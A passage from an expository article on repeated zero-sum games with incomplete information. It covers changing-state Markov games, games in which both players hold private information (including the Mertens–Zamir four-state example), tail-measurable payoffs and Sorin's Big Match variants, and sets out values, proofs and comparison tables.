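Bressaud and Quas construct a rule for player 2 that depends on all the rows player 1 has played since the last one that revealed the state for certain. There can be any number of these rows, so they use methods from dynamical systems theory to keep the calculation manageable. They prove that player 1's strategy remains optimal up to s = 0.719. They also tested 10,000 random values of s between 0.719 and 0.732, and the strategy was optimal for all of them.

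The strategy fails slightly above this range. Bressaud and Quas prove that player 1 can do better at a value of s near 0.7328, though only by about 5 × 10⁻²² per stage. At s = 3/4 the improvement is larger but still tiny, from 0.35267910 to 0.35267964. Player 1 achieves this improvement by deviating slightly when player 2's belief in the likelier state has fallen to about 0.52. The deviation reduces the expected payoff at that stage by 1 per cent but leads to more favourable beliefs later. So a strategy that is optimal for the present stage can fail even when player 1 updates it constantly and reveals as little as possible.

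Hörner and colleagues showed that the strategy is optimal again at s ≈ 0.7589, where it leads to only four different beliefs and secures a payoff of about 0.348.

The table compares the long-run guarantees. The last column shows what player 2 concedes by remembering only the last row played, so the true value lies between that figure and the best of the other three columns.

| s | Repeat the matching row | Ignore the state | Update the one-stage optimum | Player 2's one-row memory |
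|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.429 | 0.429 |
| 2/3 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.353 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.248 | 0.346 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.333 |

At s = 0.9, updating the one-stage optimal strategy already does slightly worse than ignoring the state. At s = 1, the state is fixed and the value is 1/4.

#### States that change very slowly

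The state also becomes nearly fixed from one stage to the next when the players act more and more often while the state changes at the same rate per hour. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan, 2019) gives an algorithm for the limiting value when there are two states and later payoffs count for less. Player 1's optimal strategy alternates between hiding and revealing information about the state. While player 1 hides it, player 2's belief drifts towards the long-run frequencies of the states. Player 1 reveals information only to keep the belief out of ranges where hiding would give player 1 a low payoff.

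Their first two examples use the matrices of Games A and B, up to relabelling, with one state that is never left once entered. In Game A, player 1 reveals the state at every stage and gets 0, so repeating the one-stage optimal strategy still works. In Game B, player 1 ignores the state and always plays the optimal action of the average game at the current belief. This action changes over time because the belief drifts, so player 1 cannot play i.i.d. even when ignoring the state.

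For instance, suppose Game B starts in state a and switches to b at a random time, at a rate equal to the discount rate, and player 2 knows this. Player 1 gradually raises the probability of Top from 0 towards 1, and the game is worth 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Player 1 gains because player 2, who knew the state at the start, becomes increasingly unsure of it.

In Game C, player 1 has to keep a draw when the state is fixed but revise it from time to time when the state changes. Suppose that the state stays the same with probability 0.9 and that player 1 has just played Top, leaving player 2 with a posterior of 3/4 for state a. By the next stage, that belief falls to 0.7. Player 1 can split it back into 3/4 and 1/4 by playing Top again with probability 0.964 in state a and 0.75 in state b. Player 1 then keeps the same row 90 per cent of the time, and player 2's posterior after each move is always 3/4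 or 1/4.

This secures 1 at every stage, whereas repeating the one-stage optimum secures only 4(1 − s), or 0.4, after the first stage. Repeating the one-stage optimum is better only if s is between 1/2 and 3/4. *Markov games with frequent actions and incomplete information* (2013) describes the continuous-time counterpart, in which the belief jumps between two values at random times.

#### Patience and the starting belief

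Sorin showed that when the state is fixed, the discounted value never rises as the players become more patient. Shaiderman proved in December 2025 that this is also true when the state changes, if the prior equals the long-run frequencies of the states. In Game B with a changing state, that prior is 1/2.

The proof idea is to imagine that player 2 forgets the whole past with probability λ before each stage. Starting from this prior, each lapse restarts the game, and the average payoff between lapses corresponds to the discounted payoff with rate λ. More frequent lapses cannot hurt player 1, because a player 2 who remembers more could always ignore the extra information. A higher λ, meaning less patience, therefore cannot lower the value.

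From other starting beliefs, patience can help player 1. Shaiderman cites an earlier result with Ehud Lehrer that certain weighted averages of the values at different priors never fall as patience grows. In the changing Game B, this result covers the case where both players know the first state. Player 1 gets 0 if only the first stage counts, but the value rises with patience because player 2's knowledge goes out of date. At s = 0.6, the value rises from 0 towards 0.43 when the first state is known, and falls from 0.5 towards 0.43 when the prior is 1/2.

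Together, the two results explain the faster convergence that Shaiderman found for changing states. If the state keeps changing and the chain is aperiodic, the gap to the long-run value is at most of order λ log(1/λ). When λ falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, this bound shrinks by a factor of 50, compared with 10 for the √λ bound.

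## Is there always a value to secure?

In the standard model, both players can secure cav u(p) in the long run. This can fail if player 2 also has private information, or if the payoff is not a long-run average. The highest payoff that player 1 can secure may then be less than the lowest payoff that player 2 can hold player 1 to. In that case the long game has no value, even though every n-stage game still has one by the minimax theorem.

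### When both players have a secret

Aumann and Maschler also studied games in which each player knows a different part of the state. In the version Renault sets out, chance draws player 1's part from a prior p and, independently, player 2's part from a prior q. Both players know p and q. The two parts together determine the payoff matrix.

If neither player uses the secret, they repeat an average game with value u(p, q). Player 1 can do better by splitting p, which replaces u with its concavification in p, written cav_p. Player 2 can split q in the same way. Since player 2 wants a low payoff, this replaces u with its convexification in q, the largest convex function that is nowhere above it, written vex_q. Aumann and Maschler proved that

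- player 1 can secure cav_p vex_q u(p, q) and no more;
- player 2 can hold the payoff to vex_q cav_p u(p, q) and no lower.

The order of the two operations matters because it is the order in which the players reveal information. In player 1's formula, player 1 splits p first, and player 2 then chooses how to split q, knowing the new p. In player 2's formula, player 2 goes first. Going second is better, so player 1's amount is never above player 2's. The long game has a value exactly when these amounts are equal. In *Minmax and maxmin of repeated games with incomplete information*, Mertens and Zamir credit this condition to Aumann, Maschler and Stearns.

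Each player has to reveal information first, because a strategy secures an amount only if it works against an opponent who knows it. Suppose player 2 knows player 1's strategy. The expected sum of squared changes in the posterior about player 1's secret is bounded, so player 2 can start with moves that don't depend on player 2's own secret and that induce nearly all the change player 1's strategy allows. After that, player 1 reveals almost nothing more, and player 2 can decide what to reveal. The delay doesn't reduce player 2's long-run average payoff. Player 1 can wait in the same way when player 1 knows player 2's strategy.

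### An example with four states

Mertens and Zamir found a game in which the two amounts differ. Player 1 knows whether the first half of the state is a or a′, and player 2 knows whether the second half is b or b′. All four combinations are equally likely. Each cell lists the payoffs against player 2's four columns.

| State | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1, 1, 1, −1 |
| a, b′ | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
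| a′, b | −1, 1, −1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| a′, b′ | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |

Let p be the probability of a and q the probability of b. In the average game, Top pays plus or minus (p − q) and Bottom pays plus or minus (1 − p − q), with the signs depending on the column. The four columns cover all four combinations of signs, so player 2 can always make both rows pay a negative amount (or zero). Player 1 then does best to play the row with the smaller loss, which gives

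u(p, q) = −min(|p − q|, |1 − p − q|).

This is minus the distance from q to the nearer of p and 1 − p. Player 1 wants that distance to be small, and player 2 wants it to be large.

Suppose player 1 reveals first. If player 1 reveals nothing, both points are at 1/2, and player 2 can reveal everything, which moves q to 0 or 1, 1/2 away from both points. If player 1 reveals everything, the points are 0 and 1, and player 2 can keep q at 1/2, again 1/2 away from both. Player 1 does best to split p into 1/4 and 3/4. Whichever value p takes, the two points are then 1/4 and 3/4, and no q is more than 1/4 away from the nearer one. So player 1 can secure −1/4.

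Now suppose player 2 reveals first. Whatever the new q is, player 1 can split p into q and 1 − q with equal probability, since these average to 1/2. The distance is then 0, so player 2 cannot hold the payoff below 0.

Player 2 can secure 0 by playing each column with probability 1/4 at every stage, because the four payoffs in every cell add up to 0. Player 1 needs both techniques from the standard model to secure −1/4. Player 1 first makes a single draw, with the same probabilities as in Game C, to move the posterior to 1/4 or 3/4. Player 1 is then in the position of an uninformed player facing an informed one, and keeps separate accounts for b and b′ to hold both at −1/4 or above.

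If player 1 ignores past columns, player 2 can hold the expected payoff to −1/2 by always playing column 1 in b and column 2 in b′. When the first half of the state is a, Top gives 0 in b and −1 in b′, and Bottom gives the reverse. When it is a′, the two rows swap roles. Every row therefore has an expected payoff of −1/2 unless player 1 learns from the columns. The one-stage game also has value −1/2, and every strategy of player 1 is optimal in it. If player 1 repeats any of these strategies, player 1 loses twice as much as necessary.

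### What happens in games of known length

The n-stage values still converge. Mertens and Zamir proved in 1971 that their limit is the only continuous function f that satisfies both

f = vex_q max{u, f} and f = cav_p min{u, f}.

The discounted values have the same limit, and the n-stage values approach it with an error of order 1/√n at most.

The equations describe a game with a deadline, in which waiting can now hurt a player. Here f(p, q) can be read as the value per stage of the rest of a long game. If u is above f at the current posteriors, each stage in which nobody reveals anything gives player 1 more than f, so player 2 has to reveal something. In the first equation, player 2 therefore splits q, counting the larger of u and f at each posterior. If u is below f, player 1 has to reveal something, and the second equation handles this case in the same way.

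Solving the equations for the four-state example gives f(1/2, 1/2) = −1/8. We can check this along the two lines through the prior:

- With p fixed at 1/2, u is −|q − 1/2|. The solution f is −1/8 for q between 1/4 and 3/4, and rises to 0 at both ends. The larger of u and f has a bump around q = 1/2, where u reaches 0. Convexification cuts off the bump and leaves f.
- With q fixed at 1/2, u is −|p − 1/2|, and f is the smaller of this and −1/8. The smaller of u and f is therefore f itself, which is already concave in p.

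If both players know that the game will last a million stages, for example, player 1 can secure an average of about −1/8 and player 2 can hold player 1 to that. If they don't know the length, player 1 can secure only −1/4, and player 2 can only hold player 1 to 0. Knowing the length therefore improves the average each player can guarantee by about 1/8 per stage.

These results are consistent because the strategy that secures −1/8 may depend on n. Laraki and Sorin describe this as a drawback of studying only the limit of the values, because a player may need to know exactly how long the game will last to play well.

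In some other games, even the finite values v_n may have no limit. Castellon Koltun and colleagues cite a 1985 result by Sorin and Zamir for games in which player 1 knows the state but not what player 2 believes about it, and a 2016 result by Ziliotto for games in which the players only partially observe a changing state.

### Payoffs that depend only on the long run

Even if only player 1 has a secret, the long game may have no value when the payoff is not a long-run average. For example, an investor may care about how much profits fluctuate as well as their average, and a research project may succeed only if breakthroughs are frequent enough. Castellon Koltun and colleagues study payoffs that are tail-measurable, meaning that changing finitely many actions doesn't change the payoff. Long-run averages have this property, but discounted payoffs don't because the first stage always carries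 some weight.

Their theorem, from December 2025, is that player 1's best guarantee is still cav u(p) for every bounded tail-measurable payoff. Here u(p) is the value of the whole infinite game when neither player knows the state. As before, player 1 can secure this amount by releasing information just once, at the start.

The proof that player 1 cannot secure more uses the same reply by player 2 as the proof for long-run averages. Player 2 changes strategy only when the posterior has moved noticeably. These changes divide the game into finitely many blocks, and a tail-measurable payoff does not depend on the blocks that have ended.

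The harder step concerns the last block, which never ends. Player 2's strategy there is good against a player 1 who ignores the secret, but player 1 may still be using it a little. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a course of play in one state, divided by its overall probability, is the factor by which that play changes the state's posterior. In the last block this factor stays close to 1, so every course of play is about equally likely in every state. If player 1 used the rule for one particular state in all of them, the expected payoff would hardly change. But that would be a strategy that ignores the secret, and player 2 can hold it to about u at the current posterior. Averaging over the posteriors gives at most about cav u(p). (The factor is hard to control for states that have become very unlikely. Player 2 then drops such a state and treats the rest as a game with fewer states.)

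This reply requires player 2 to know player 1's strategy. In the standard model, player 2 could do without this knowledge by tracking the payoffs for each state, but a general tail-measurable payoff has no stage payoffs to track.

#### A game where player 2 cannot match cav u

Castellon Koltun and colleagues give an example in which player 2 does strictly worse. The players take turns choosing Act or Pass. The two states are equally likely, and the payoff depends on who plays Act infinitely often.

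| | State a | State b |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2 plays Act infinitely often | −1 | 2 |
| Only player 1 does | −2 | 1 |
| Neither does | 0 | 0 |

If nobody knew the state, player 2's Acts would make the payoff 1/2 on average, and player 1's would make it −1/2. Both players would therefore eventually stop playing Act, so u(1/2) is 0.

Player 1 can secure 1/4 by using the secret once. In state b, player 1 tosses a coin and plays Act forever if it lands heads and Pass forever if it lands tails. In state a, player 1 always plays Pass. The probability that the state is b and the coin lands heads is 1/4, and player 1 then gets at least 1. Otherwise, the posterior probability of state a is 2/3, and the expected payoff is 0 whether or not player 2 keeps playing Act. The total is 1/4, which is cav u(1/2).

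Player 2 can hold the payoff to 1/2 by always playing Pass, since player 1 then gets 0 in state a and 1 in state b. No strategy of player 2 does better:

1. Fix player 2's strategy, and let r be the probability that player 2 plays Act infinitely often if player 1 always passes.
2. Player 1 passes for a long time in both states. After enough turns, the history shows, with an error as small as player 1 likes, whether player 2 will go on playing Act forever against a player who keeps passing.
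3. In state a, player 1 keeps passing, for an expected payoff of −r.
4. In state b, player 1 keeps passing if player 2 is going to play Act infinitely often, and gets 2. If not, player 1 starts playing Act and gets at least 1. The expected payoff is at least 2r + (1 − r) = 1 + r.
5. The average over the two states is at least (−r + 1 + r)/2 = 1/2, apart from the small error.

As in the game with two secrets, the player who knows the other's strategy can wait at no cost until the other is committed.

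Castellon Koltun and colleagues show that the same gap remains if a player has to play Act in more than 10 per cent of stages in the long run. The gap therefore arises not only because a player can do something "infinitely often" in a vanishing share of stages, which does not affect long-run averages.

### When one action can fix the payoff forever

Sorin had found games without a value four decades earlier, by combining one-sided information with the Big Match. Sorin's *“Big Match” with Lack of Information on one Side (Part I)* studies games where player 1 has a row that ends the strategic part of the game. His *Stochastic Games with Incomplete Information* works out one example, Game B with asterisks in the top row. As in the Big Match, an asterisk means that the payoff repeats forever.

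| | State a: Left | State a: Right | State b: Left | State b: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1* | 0* | 0* | 0* |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the ordinary Game B, player 2 has to react to past rows to hold player 1 to 1/4. Here reacting doesn't help, because while the game is still open, player 1 has only played Bottom, and once player 1 plays Top, it is too late to react. At prior 1/2, player 2's best guarantee is therefore the one-stage value, 1/2, and repeating a one-stage optimal action secures it.

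To show that player 2 cannot do better, suppose player 1 knows player 2's strategy. Player 1 plays Bottom until player 2's probability of playing Left, given only Bottoms so far, is about as high as it will ever be. Call this probability y. In state a, player 1 then plays Top, which earns y forever in expectation. In state b, player 1 keeps playing Bottom, which earns about 1 − y or more at every later stage, because player 2's probability of playing Left will never rise much above y. The average over the two states is about 1/2 or more.

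Player 1's own best guarantee is lower, and equals the limit of the n-stage values. In a long game of known length, player 1 can secure it by always playing Bottom in state b and playing Top at a random time in state a. Suppose a fraction t of the game has passed. Top against Left then earns 1 for the remaining fraction, 1 − t, so player 1 has to play Top at a rate proportional to 1/(1 − t) to make both columns equally good for player 2. At prior 1/2, the probability that player 1 has played Top in state a by time t is −ln(1 − t), which reaches 1 at t = 1 − 1/e, after about 63 per cent of the game. Until then, player 1 earns 1/2 per unit of time, and afterwards possibly nothing. The total is

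(1/2)(1 − 1/e) ≈ 0.316.

This is more than the 1/4 that player 1 would secure by releasing information only once, at the start, because here it matters when player 1 reveals the state. In a game of unknown length, player 1 cannot time this by how much of the game has passed. Sorin shows that player 1 can still secure the same amount by using player 2's past columns to decide when to play Top, as in Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy for the ordinary Big Match.

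Sorin's *“Big Match” with Lack of Information on One Side (Part II)* considers games in which a column fixes the payoff instead, so player 2 decides when play ends. If the asterisks in Game B are in the Left column, player 1 can secure only 1/4, and can do so by ignoring the secret. Player 2 can hold player 1 to 0.316 by drawing a threshold at random and fixing the payoff once player 1's use of Bottom exceeds it. With the best distribution of thresholds, player 2 concedes about 0.264 in state a and 0.368 in state b.

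| Game B at prior 1/2 | One-stage value | Limit of the n-stage values | Player 1 can secure | Player 2 can secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No asterisks | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Top fixes the payoff | 1/2 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 1/2 |
| Left fixes the payoff | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.316 |

The three games are identical when played once, so analyzing a single stage can't show what either player can secure in the long run. The limit of the n-stage values can't show this either, because it is 1/4 both in the ordinary game and in the version where Left fixes the payoff, but player 2 can secure 1/4 only in the ordinary game.
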